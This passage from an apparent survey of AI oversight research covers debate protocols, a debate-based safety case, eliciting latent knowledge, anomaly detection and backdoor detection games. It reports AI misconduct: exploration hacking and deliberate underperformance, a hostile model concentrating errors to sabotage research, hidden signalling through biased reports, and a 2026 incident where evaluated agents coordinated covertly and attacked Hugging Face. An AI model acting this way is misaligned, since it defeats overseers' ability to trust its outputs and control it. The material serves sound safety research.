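The *fractional block sensitivity* is the smallest total weight that achieves this. With 66 supportive papers out of 99, each supportive paper gets a weight of 1/17, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. When two-thirds of a very large number of papers are supportive, the total is 4, the figure Li and colleagues use. With 50 supportive papers out of 99, each needs a weight of 1, for a total of 50. These totals match the values of ρ for stability in prover-estimator debate because the two conditions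 are equivalent.

Bob draws each subclaim in proportion to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, her false answers form a sensitive block, since correcting them all would reverse the conclusion. That block has weight at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ, so Bob draws a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ. Alice then has to defend a false claim at the next level, where the same reasoning applies. After d levels, she loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

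The weights don't have to be equal. Suppose the conclusion also requires that all the papers use a key term in the same sense. This subclaim is a sensitive block by itself, so it needs a weight of 1, which raises the total from 3.9 to 4.9. Bob now checks this subclaim about 20% of the time, whereas a uniform draw from the 100 subclaims would pick it 1% of the time. The robustness condition of Chen and colleagues treats all answers equally, so requiring arguments to tolerate errors in even 1% of the answers would exclude this one.

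*Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems from the UK AI Security Institute, predicts that most practical arguments will contain at least one point where a mistake invalidates the whole argument, such as the interpretation of the question. By this measure, an argument can have a few such points but not many.

The proof assumes that the combining rule rejects any split in which true answers to the subclaims would not settle the claim, and people must be able to check this easily. Otherwise, Alice could support a false claim with true but irrelevant subclaims. Bob's calculation can also be difficult. For a majority vote, the weights follow from symmetry, but an arbitrary rule can have almost 2^q sensitive blocks.

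### The cost of five levels

With 99 subclaims per split and five splits, Alice's full argument has 99⁵ subclaims at the bottom, or about 9.5 billion. If the sensitivity is 4 at every split, one debate exposes a false answer with probability at least 1/4⁵, or 1 in 1,024. An honest Alice never loses, so a single loss in repeated debates proves her answer wrong. About 4,700 debates expose a false answer with 99% probability. In general, for d splits with sensitivity ρ and a question of length n, the number of debates grows as ρ^d log n if the chance of missing a false answer must shrink at least as fast as some fixed power of 1/n.

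| Method | Questions for people | Subclaims Alice has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| People check everything | 9.5 billion | None |
| Doubly-efficient debate | 1 | More than 9.5 billion |
| Sensitivity protocol, 99% confidence | About 4,700 | At most 2.3 million |

Doubly-efficient debate, the earlier protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, needs the least human input but requires Alice to write out the whole argument. In the new protocol, she answers only 99 subclaims at each of five levels, or 495 per debate.

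The saving disappears if an argument depends on every step. Suppose Alice defends a proof of 1,024 steps by splitting it in half ten times. Both halves must be right, so the sensitivity is 2 at every split, which multiplies to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, over the ten splits. The protocol then needs at least as many debates as the proof has steps.

### Two gains over the 2025 protocol

One advantage of the worst-case guarantee is that it covers each question separately. In their July 2026 revision of the prover-estimator paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote that they believed an average-case analysis was necessary. Four of the paper's six authors published the worst-case protocol three months later.

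Honesty is also now a *dominant strategy*, meaning that each debater does best by following the protocol honestly whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob had to choose his strategy in response to Alice's finished one, and the bound on his effort contained a factor of 2^(3q). For a split into 99 papers that factor is 2^297, so the old theorem offered no practical assurance for such an argument. In the new protocol, Bob only solves for the weights and draws a subclaim.

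Li and colleagues argue that training for dominant strategies is more stable, but they did not test this with models. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, point out that most debate theory assumes that debaters already know how the judge decides, while debaters in training have to learn this from verdicts. They construct problems that opposing debaters can never learn but that cooperating debaters learn after a fixed number of mistakes.

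The new Bob also needs no knowledge of the subject, so an ordinary program with a source of random numbers could do his job. The protocol is closer to a well-designed spot check than to an argument between two experts, which raises the question of whether a Bob who used his own knowledge could do better.

### Why other protocols cannot do much better

To prove a limit, Li and colleagues made the task as easy as they could. They combine an honest Bob and the judge into a single *checker*, which sees Alice's whole argument down to the bottom-level questions and may ask her anything. They count only m, the number of times the checker looks up a human answer.

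Suppose exactly 66 of 99 papers actually support the conclusion. However the checker chooses m papers, an average set of 17 supportive papers receives at most 17/66 of the lookups, so some set receives no more than that. An adversary can make those 17 papers flawed and leave the others unchanged. The conclusion is now false, but the checker can notice only if it looks up one of the 17, which happens with probability at most 17m/66, or roughly m/4. Questioning Alice doesn't help, because she can behave identically in both cases.

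With d splits these fractions multiply, so the change affects the checker's probability of accepting by at most m/ρ^d. To be right with probability 1 − ε in both cases, the checker needs

m ≥ (1 − 2ε)ρ^d.

For a sensitivity of 4, five splits and 90% confidence, that is at least 820 human answers. The protocol needs about 2,360 for the same confidence, so an ideal replacement could cut that number by at most about two-thirds.

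The limit applies to a particular argument, and a less fragile argument for the same conclusion would have a lower limit. The limit also assumes that the bottom-level questions are all different. If 99 subclaims depended on the same question, one answer would settle them all.

### Opening the black box

In the proof, the adversary can change people's answers about any 17 papers without affecting their answers about the rest. Real judgments are more connected. If people reject one paper because of its statistical method, they will probably reject others that use the same method, so the checker can learn about many papers from one answer. A protocol could use such connections to do better than the bound, but they would have to be stated precisely enough for a proof and be true of people.

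Chen and colleagues' low-degree polynomials are one example of added structure, but nobody knows how to express human judgment in that form. Shamir's proof that single-prover protocols reach all of PSPACE uses the code of the computation. Li and colleagues consider this approach implausible for people because it would require reading the code that implements human judgment, but they leave open whether a weaker assumption would be enough.

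Another suggestion is to use Bob's abilities. The checker in the proof can learn about a high-level claim only by looking up answers at the bottom. A Bob who could judge high-level claims directly could follow one false claim down through the levels, as in the 2018 version of debate. A dishonest Alice prevents this by choosing claims that neither of them can judge, which is the obfuscated arguments problem again. A better protocol might exploit the limits on Alice's own computing power, but nobody has found one that does.

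### How little the judge has to read

The bound of Li and colleagues is consistent with the earlier result that a judge can settle a dispute about a million-gate circuit by reading 23 bits. The judge reads those 23 bits after a Bob with unlimited computing power has found the error, whereas the bound also counts the answers that Bob looks up during his search.

In *Debate is efficient with your time* (February 2026), Brown-Cohen and colleagues define *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits that a judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to be sure of the right verdict when the honest debater plays perfectly. A judge that reads ℓ bits one at a time, using each to decide where to look next, has fewer than 2^ℓ places it could ever look. So if the answer can depend on any of a million input bits, the judge must read at least 20. Reading at random would lower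 this minimum by at most about three bits.

For harder problems, the debaters first hold an ordinary debate. Alice then writes out, gate by gate, how the judge would calculate the verdict, and Bob names a gate that he says is wrong. If the judge's calculation takes a trillion gates, the judge reads 43 bits and can skip nearly all of the debate.

Proving that some problems require the judge to read even slightly more than the minimum would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity. If a specific problem in NP required the judge to read log₂ n + 6 bits, every circuit that solves it would need at least 8n gates, but the best such bound anyone has proved is about 5n.

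These figures are a poor guide to how much human time a debate would take. Checking one logic gate takes seconds, while deciding whether a study's method is sound might take an expert a day. The construction also requires the debaters to write the judge's reasoning as a circuit, which they can't do if the judge is a person. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list several open questions, including what happens when the debaters have limited computing power, when the judge is as opaque as a language model, and when the question depends on human values. They ran no experiments with real models.

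### When the judge makes mistakes

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that most formal work on debate treats human judgments as the definition of what is correct. The paper instead models a person who may carry out a check incorrectly. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person performs the check incorrectly, and each application has to supply both rates.

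Mistakes are a particular problem for the sensitivity protocol, which condemns Alice if she loses a single debate. If people answer 1% of the bottom-level questions wrongly, an honest Alice loses about 47 of 4,700 debates, and a dishonest one may lose only about five more. Asking seven people each question and taking the majority answer would reduce the error rate to less than one in a million, provided their mistakes are independent. An honest Alice would then win all 4,700 debates more than 99% of the time, but people would have to give about 33,000 answers.

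A majority vote doesn't remove mistakes that people share. UK AISI lists as an open problem whether the estimator in prover-estimator debate could block questions that exploit those mistakes.

Wrong verdicts can also do lasting damage in training. Lechner and colleagues prove that for any constant c above 1, there are problems that debaters can learn after c mistakes if every verdict is right. On the same problems, k wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to c × k. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after each attempt, k wrong labels add only slightly more than k mistakes in the long run. A learner in a debate sees only a verdict on the arguments, never the correct answer. Lechner and colleagues constructed these problems for the proof, and nobody knows how common they are in practice.

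### Accurate claims chosen for another purpose

Even with a perfect judge, the winner can use different arguments to reach the same correct verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A model could win with accurate evidence chosen to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage. Nobody asked about the cause, so nobody checks that suggestion, but the judge may believe it.

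In doubly-efficient debate, Alice reports a probability at each step. The rules have to tolerate small errors because both debaters estimate these probabilities from samples. Alice can therefore shift all her reports slightly up or down to signal a hidden fact. A small enough shift barely affects her chance of winning, but the information builds up over many steps.

As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob challenge Alice's average error over a run of steps as well as her error at one step. Averaging over 100 steps exposes shifts about ten times smaller but gives the judge more work. Alice can still use even smaller shifts, and the remedy covers only this way of conveying information.

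The problem also arises outside debate. *Unexploitable search* (Pfau and Irving, 2025) describes a model that gives researchers sound advice about which experiments to run but systematically fails to mention what they have overlooked. Each answer may earn a high reward, but the pattern across answers causes harm.

Pfau and Irving propose a game to make such patterns harder to sustain. Bob secretly picks a test for some kind of bad answer, and Alice then answers a question. When the test flags her answer, Bob wins only if he can produce an unflagged answer that is about as good. Because Alice doesn't know the test, she does best by varying her answers instead of always favouring those that serve one hidden aim. If every bad answer has a good one of similar quality close to it, perfect play makes at least half of her answers good.

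One reader objected that half is far too low, and that Bob could also pick tests that flag good answers, which would push a well-behaved model towards bad ones. The reader preferred to penalise a model for departing from what a careful person would do. This penalty resembles a quantilizer's use of a trusted base distribution and limits a capable model in the same way.

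## From a theorem about debate to a claim about a trained model

The debate theorems describe what happens when both debaters play well, but a developer needs to know whether a particular trained model is safe to use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) try to connect the two in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute. The paper outlines a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a stated context. This outline is an informal reduction, like the earlier splits of alignment into subproblems. Buhl and colleagues wrote the paper a month before prover-estimator debate appeared, with that protocol in mind.

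### A research agent in an offline data centre

The sketch covers a slightly superhuman agent that does AI research inside an AI company. The danger is that it sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results. Developers send it a technical question, and it works for about 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection. It then returns a paper that would have taken a person one or two weeks, and the developers reset the data centre. Another copy of the model advises researchers in conversation but can't run code, and needs a separate, similar safety case. The sketch excludes questions that involve value judgments.

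The argument rests on four claims.

| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| If neither debater can do noticeably better by changing its strategy, the answers are mostly correct | A proof about the protocol, and evidence that people judge the final subclaims reliably |
| Training has reached that equilibrium | Signs that training has levelled off, and evidence that the model has not left highly rewarded behaviour untried |
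| The error rate stays low in deployment | Continued debate and retraining, often enough to stop the model drifting |
| That error rate cannot lead to a disaster | An estimate of how many bad actions a disaster would take, and of how many the agent can commit |

Buhl and colleagues did not think that anyone could make a strong argument of this kind with the techniques of 2025.

### From good play to correct answers

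Developers can't check most of the agent's answers directly, so the sketch compares them with the output of M, an imaginary process that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and has a simulated human judge rule on every branch. M would take too much computation to run. The debate protocol must give nearly the same answers as M, and M's answers must be mostly true even when its inputs contain small errors.

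The theorem for prover-estimator debate covers the comparison with M if the arguments are stable. No theorem settles whether M finds the truth, because that depends on people and arguments. For example, a dishonest argument could use a word in different senses in two subclaims, and no judge would notice if each saw only one subclaim. Cross-examination can catch this, but prover-estimator debate can't. In addition, the judge used in training is a model that imitates people, so its judgments might differ from theirs, perhaps because it colludes with the debaters.

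Experiments can test whether debate helps judges on questions with known answers. They usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early results. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger language models also helped weaker judges in this setting. But when Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) removed the hidden text, debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered alone.

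Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, suggest when debate helps if no information is hidden from the judge. They tested five pairs of a stronger debater and a weaker judge on programming problems and logic puzzles. A proposer gave a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and the judge decided whether it was correct. Compared with consultancy, debate raised the judge's score, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, by 7 to 16 points for three pairs and had no measurable effect for the other two. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions, which matters in training because a judge that accepts wrong solutions rewards them.

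In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge often summarised the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. They also found that rebuttals added nothing measurable to the critic's first statement. This is a little discouraging for the theory, in which long exchanges let a weak judge settle hard questions, although these debates did not split claims into smaller ones.

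Carro and colleagues tested people as well as models, with 507 participants across five experiments. The topics were scientific and technological developments that few people know about, and roughly half of the participants started with the wrong general belief. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, judges chose the correct statement 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3%. Consultancy produced no improvement. Even after a debate, judges did only slightly better than chance, which is 50% with two statements. A weighted vote among several judges was correct 65.3% of the time.

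The results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Each debater had only three turns of up to 100 words, so the experiment is little evidence of how people would judge the small questions at the end of a long debate. It does show that debate can correct some mistaken beliefs and still leave judges unreliable.

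### Has training found the best strategies?

A correct answer at equilibrium is useful only if training reaches that equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues worry most about *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training cannot reinforce it. For example, Bob might know an objection that would expose Alice's errors but never raise it. Rewards would level off, and the developers might conclude that both debaters were playing as well as they could.

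The sketch therefore requires an *exploration guarantee*, evidence that the model has not left highly rewarded behaviour untried. This spares developers from having to define "scheming", because they only have to show that the model isn't passing up much reward. But training records contain only the strategies the model tried, so they can't show what an untried strategy would have earned.

Buhl and colleagues list several possible methods, each with gaps:

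- Developers could freeze Alice and train Bob further. If Alice's reward hardly falls, she was probably not holding back. But Bob might hold back during the extra training too.
- They could draw many answers from a trusted model and keep the best, to estimate how much reward further exploration should bring. A weaker trusted model could still miss strategies that only the stronger one would find.
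- They could look inside the network for signs that training stopped because of poor exploration. Buhl and colleagues expect to need new techniques of this kind.

Researchers wrote in 2025 that they did not know how to get a robust guarantee, and nobody has published one since. One research goal listed in UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* is to prove that agents can't deliberately underperform.

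The concern is no longer purely hypothetical. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models that could resist reinforcement learning, and found that frontier models sometimes reason about suppressing their exploration when they know enough about their training. Brown, Kirch and colleagues studied deliberate underperformance in debate training, using small models. Performance recovered more slowly with weaker judges and with longer debates, which are also the conditions in which people would most need debate. In the longer debates, this seemed to be mainly because improvement on other topics stopped carrying over, rather than because the models hid their underperformance well.

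### What debate training has achieved

In an early experiment, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) raised judges' accuracy by 4 percentage points by training language models to debate (*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*). They found no such improvement from training consultants.

The strongest result so far is from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems. The model wrote solutions as Alice and criticised them as Bob. Verdicts from a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, determined the main reward.

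Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. Her accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With Bob, it peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Rewarding Alice directly for correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that and training without Bob. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

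The result depended on limiting Bob's critiques to 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. When the researchers instructed Alice to give wrong answers, training overrode the instruction, but they call this a relatively mild test.

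They also checked whether training had settled by matching each version of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. After about 40% of training, neither player improved consistently. This is evidence of a *local* equilibrium, in which small changes no longer help but the players might not have tried a much better strategy. In a separate experiment, they rewarded Bob for saying whether solutions were correct, and he learned to do so accurately. He learned much more slowly when the reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. Bob's reward had levelled off early in the main experiment, so a flat reward curve doesn't show that a model has used all its abilities.

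The experiment used ordinary critiques rather than the prover-estimator protocol, which Guan and Hou failed to train with smaller models.

### Learning from verdicts alone

Debaters could fail to learn even if they explored willingly, because they have to work out from verdicts how the judge decides. Lechner and colleagues show that when debaters learn this way, the usual aim of losing as few debates as possible can mislead them.

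In one of their examples, Alice and Bob face the same yes-or-no question every round. Alice gives an answer and picks one of two arguments. If she picks the good argument, the judge gives the correct verdict. If she picks the bad one, the judge agrees with whatever Bob says. Suppose Alice starts with the wrong answer and the bad argument, which happens a quarter of the time if she picks at random, and Bob agrees with her. The judge declares her right, so she has no reason to change and gives the wrong answer in every later round.

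Bob has no incentive to disagree if he wants to minimise his worst-case losses, because in the worst case Alice has the right answer and the good argument, and he loses whatever he says. Lechner and colleagues suggest counting only the losses Bob could have avoided. He then does best by always disagreeing, and the expected number of wrong answers is at most 1.5.

This scoring doesn't always help. Opposing debaters can still be wrong half the time on a problem that cooperating debaters learn after at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues conclude that training with cooperating agents deserves more attention. But cooperation is risky if the debaters are misaligned, because the case for debate depends on one of them exposing the other's lies.

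Wrong verdicts make learning even harder, since k of them can multiply the number of mistakes by a factor on the order of k. If cooperating debaters can learn a problem after d mistakes with a perfect judge, a method from Lechner and colleagues keeps the expected number of mistakes with k wrong verdicts to at most 16 × d × k. Suppose d is 10 and the judge gets 1% of 100,000 debates wrong, so k is 1,000. The limit is then 160,000 mistakes, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the number of debates.

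These bounds let an adversary choose which verdicts are wrong. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out in training and worry only about systematic ones. The results of Lechner and colleagues suggest that even a low rate of systematic errors could do a lot of damage.

### A hundred errors of the model's choosing

To keep the error rate low in deployment, the developers continue to hold debates about the agent's answers and actions, and regularly retrain it on the results. Before anyone uses a finished paper, a version of the model trained as a checker debates the paper several times, and the paper has to pass every time. Repeating the debate helps catch random mistakes but not a flaw the judge always misses.

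Kenton and colleagues provide some support for continued training, since their judge stayed accurate through many training steps. But their test problems came from the same source as their training problems, so they did not test how well the method works when tasks change or when the model behaves differently in deployment.

Some errors would remain even if retraining worked as planned. The low-stakes bound assumed a perfect training signal. With an error rate of ε, Buhl and colleagues add a term of ρεT, where ρ is the largest possible loss from one decision and T is the number of decisions. For the purchasing assistant whose mistakes cost at most $10, an error rate of 0.1% adds at most one cent per decision, however long the system runs, which a company could easily afford.

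For a research agent, it matters which actions are wrong. At an error rate of 0.1%, an agent that takes 100,000 actions makes 100 errors. UK AISI points out that learning theory normally treats such errors as random, whereas the worst case for safety is a model that chooses which actions to get wrong.

Suppose the 100,000 actions are divided into 100 runs of 1,000, and sabotage requires ten bad actions in the same run. If the errors are random and independent, each run contains one on average, and the chance that a given run contains ten or more is about one in nine million. But a hostile model could behave perfectly in 90 runs and put ten errors in each of the other ten. It would sabotage ten papers with the same overall error rate. To rule this out by counting errors, the developers would need fewer than ten across all 100 runs, or an error rate below 0.01%.

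The sketch partly accounts for this by assuming that every error does as much harm as possible, then comparing the expected number of errors in a run with the number that sabotage would take. In the example, the agent averages one error per run and needs ten for sabotage, so the comparison looks reassuring even though the hostile model succeeds. The developers would also have to show that the model can't concentrate its errors in particular runs. Buhl and colleagues hope that people are less likely to miss serious errors than minor ones, in which case the remaining errors might be harmless. That is plausible, but a hostile model would look for serious errors that people miss.

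### The containment assumption after July 2026

The agent could do harm through false papers, through malicious code hidden in its output, or by escaping from the data centre. Buhl and colleagues work through only the first. Their argument requires that separate runs cannot coordinate, because otherwise the errors allowed in each could add up to a larger plan.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) examined a July 2026 incident in which isolation failed. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

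This case shows that developers can be wrong about whether their agents are isolated. It does not show that an offline data centre like the one in the sketch would fail, because this case did not involve one. If 1,200 agents can coordinate and each makes one error on average, they have about 1,200 errors to combine, whereas sabotage in the earlier example took ten.

METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. This matters for the safety case too, because an agent that has learned how its judge works can put its errors where the judge will miss them.

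*Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that OpenAI's frontier training now runs without live internet access and that its strongest models continually test the containment. This brings OpenAI's practice closer to the sketch. Failed attacks by capable models are useful evidence only if the models are trying to find weaknesses. A model that wanted to escape later might not report a weakness it had found, so the containment test may also need an exploration guarantee.

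### Safety cases in practice

OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, and requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release. In 2025, Google DeepMind committed to producing safety cases, and Anthropic committed to similar documents in 2024. These commitments do not require an argument based on debate. Earlier safety case sketches argued that a model was incapable of serious harm or that safeguards would control it. Buhl and colleagues describe theirs as the first detailed one to argue that the model itself is trustworthy.

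Anthropic claimed in its risk report that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR (October 2026), in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples withheld from the public version also led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. The argument from limited capability weakens as models become more capable, so developers will eventually need a different one.

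Safety engineers have criticised how AI researchers use safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, a safety case covers a system from early development until it goes out of service. AI researchers mostly use safety cases to argue, once a model is finished, that tests have found no serious problem. But an aircraft is safe because engineers reduced its risks throughout its design, not because it passed its tests. Feakins and colleagues want developers to identify hazards from the start, record what they did about each one, and name someone responsible for accepting the remaining risk.

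This criticism applies less to the debate sketch than to most of the literature, because the sketch is largely about how developers train the model. But the sketch starts from a pre-trained model and does not cover whether different decisions before that point would have made the model safer.

Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a formality that confirms a decision already made. They see a similar concern in Ryan Greenblatt's argument that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Buhl and colleagues left blank boxes in their diagram for the missing evidence that debate arguments will be stable and that exploration hacking is the main way training could fail.

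## Detecting outputs produced for abnormal reasons

Debate catches a bad output only if one debater can show the judge what is wrong with it. Some flaws leave no visible evidence, even though the model must have taken them into account to produce its output. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) named this problem and illustrated it with a vault.

### The diamond and the cameras

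Suppose developers build an AI to guard a diamond. Its core is a predictor that takes camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and outputs the footage that would follow. People rate the predicted footage, and the AI carries out the actions whose footage they rate highest. Many action sequences are too complicated for people to understand. One might keep the diamond on its pedestal, while another might let a thief take it and make the camera show a diamond anyway. If the predicted footage is the same, people will rate both sequences equally.

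The predictor can't foresee the footage from a tampered camera without representing the tampering somewhere in its computation. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a *reporter*, which uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers can train it only on cases where people know the answer, and two very different reporters would do well on those:

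- A *direct translator* converts what the predictor has worked out into human terms.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the footage would say.

When people can't detect the tampering, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is there. The two give identical answers on correctly labelled training cases, so those cases don't favour the honest direct translator. If people label 1% of the cases wrongly, the data favours the human simulator, which can match every label, while the direct translator matches only 99%.

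As a possible remedy, ARC's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers are harder to predict, since the direct translator's answers differ between situations that look the same on camera. But a reporter could earn that reward by adding randomness to its answers.

### Looking for the normal reason

In 2022 Christiano proposed a different question, in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*: does the diamond appear on camera for the usual reason? Filan (2023), who interviewed Christiano's collaborator Mark Xu, describes the hope as detecting bad behaviour without having to know exactly what it looks like. The method, *mechanistic anomaly detection*, has three steps:

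1. Collect trusted cases in which the diamond appears safe and really is.
2. Explain, from the predictor's weights and the inputs, why it so regularly predicts a diamond that looks consistent across cameras and over time.
3. When the predictor shows a diamond on a new input, check whether the same explanation accounts for it. If not, flag the input.

The explanation for the footage might be that the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the footage doesn't change, but that explanation no longer applies. The image now stays the same because the robber copied the diamond's appearance.

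Let f(x) measure some property of the model's output on input x, and let E[f] be its average on the trusted data. For a new input x\*, the detector estimates how much of the difference f(x\*) − E[f] the normal reasons account for. Unlike ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for unusual inputs, this method treats an input as anomalous only if the model handles it in a new way, however ordinary or strange the input itself is.

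A working detector would solve the vault problem if the trusted data contained almost no tampering, someone could find the explanation, and a real diamond and a faked one appeared on the screen through different mechanisms in the model.

Deceptive alignment has a similar structure. Christiano imagines a video predictor that wants the world to contain more paperclips. In training, it decides that it must predict accurately to survive, so its answers vary only with its beliefs about the world. In deployment, it starts giving false answers to help a robot rebellion, so its answers also reflect its strategy. Both behaviours use the same parts of the network, and the reduction assumes that a detector can still tell the two sources of variation apart. It also assumes that developers have time to shut the system down and retrain it after a warning. Christiano notes that this might not be true when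 the stakes are high, because even a temporary shutdown could be catastrophic.

### Allowing for rare bad reasons

A large set of trusted data may include tampering that nobody noticed, so a complete explanation of the data may include tampering too. Christiano's rule requires only an upper limit, ε, on the share of the effect that bad reasons produce. A set of reasons is *plausibly good* if it accounts for at least 1 − ε of the effect on the trusted data. The detector flags a new input if some plausibly good set fails to account for the effect on that input.

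Suppose the diamond appears safe 60% of the time because nobody came near it, 39.5% because a locked door kept someone out, and 0.5% for some reason nobody has identified. If ε is 1%, every plausibly good set must include the first two reasons, but it can omit the third. The detector therefore flags every input that depends on the third reason, whether that reason is tampering or something harmless.

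The rule works only if sets are built from broad mechanisms, such as the terms in a sum. If a set could leave out individual cases, it could leave out any new input, and the detector would flag everything. The detector would also flag everything if a billion equally common mechanisms produced the effect and ε were one in a billion. Christiano considered this kind of false alarm manageable.

New but legitimate behaviour is a harder problem. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the trusted cases, a clever defence against a robber is as unfamiliar as tampering, and the detector may flag both. Christiano tentatively suggests adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. If the diamond is still there, its presence explains both readings, whether the AI stopped a robber or no robber came, but if a robber faked both readings, the robber's plan explains them instead. A detector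 could accept new ways of keeping the diamond safe as long as the diamond's presence is the reason the sensors agree.

### Explanations that fall short of proof

Nobody expects to prove from a large network's weights that it will predict a stable diamond. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposes a weaker standard than proof, the *heuristic argument*. It relies on a rule mathematicians already use informally. If we know the probabilities of A and B but nothing about how they are related, we estimate the probability of both as P(A) × P(B).

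For example, about one number in 9.2 near 10,000 is prime. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would be true for about one number in 85, so we would expect about 1.2 pairs of primes that differ by 2 between 10,000 and 10,100. We may then notice that a prime x in this range is odd, so x + 2 is also odd and therefore more likely to be prime. This and smaller corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%, to 1.6. There are actually four pairs. If the estimate is right, four or more would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

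A further argument can also overturn an estimate. The same method predicts 1.2 pairs in which x and x + 1 are both prime, but one of the two numbers is always even, so the right answer is zero.

Christiano and colleagues want a program, called a *heuristic estimator*, that takes a quantity and a set of such arguments and returns a best guess of the quantity. They list six properties it should have, but they knew of no estimator with all six. One property is that repeating an argument should not change the estimate. Another is that, given a proof that a quantity is at least zero, the estimate should also be at least zero.

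In the vault, suppose the camera shows a diamond in 90% of the trusted cases and the pressure plate registers its weight in 90%. If the two readings were independent, they would occur together in 81% of cases. If they occur together in 90%, a good explanation has to account for the other nine percentage points, presumably by showing that both sensors respond to the same diamond. The detector would then check whether that explanation still connects the two readings on a new input.

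### A backdoor game with a random trigger

Christiano recommended backdoors as a test case because it is easy to tell whether a detector works. A *backdoor* is a change that makes a model behave differently on inputs containing a secret trigger. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) turned backdoor detection into a security game about a class F of functions that output 0 or 1, such as all decision trees up to a certain size.

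1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, picks a distribution D of inputs and a function f from F.
2. The game draws the trigger x\* at random from D.
3. The attacker picks a second function f\* from F. It must give a different answer from f on x\*, but may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender gets f with a fresh random input or f\* with the trigger. The defender sees the function's full description, can draw further inputs from D, and must accept or reject.

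The defender wins by accepting f or rejecting f\*. The class F is *ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ* if some strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. As in the XOR cipher game, guessing wins half the time. The defender's task is easier than inspecting a whole model for hidden backdoors. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that such inspection can be infeasible even with full access to the weights.

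The order of moves matters. Suppose each function in F answers 1 on a single special input and 0 on all others. If the attacker saw the trigger first, it could choose an f whose special input was the trigger and an f\* with a different special input. Whether the defender received f or f\*, it would almost always see a function that answers 0 on an input unrelated to its special one, and could do no better than guess. Under the actual rules, the attacker commits to f before seeing the trigger. The trigger is almost never f's special input, so f\* has to answer 1 on it, and the defender wins nearly every time by rejecting whenever the answer is 1.

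A random trigger is a significant restriction if the game is meant to represent deceptive alignment, because a deceptive model might misbehave only in circumstances that suit it. Christiano and colleagues point out that if the attacker could choose the trigger, inserting an undetectable backdoor would be too easy.

### When defence is possible

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the best possible failure rate is provably proportional to ε times F's *VC dimension*, up to the 50% failure rate of guessing. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in F can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s.

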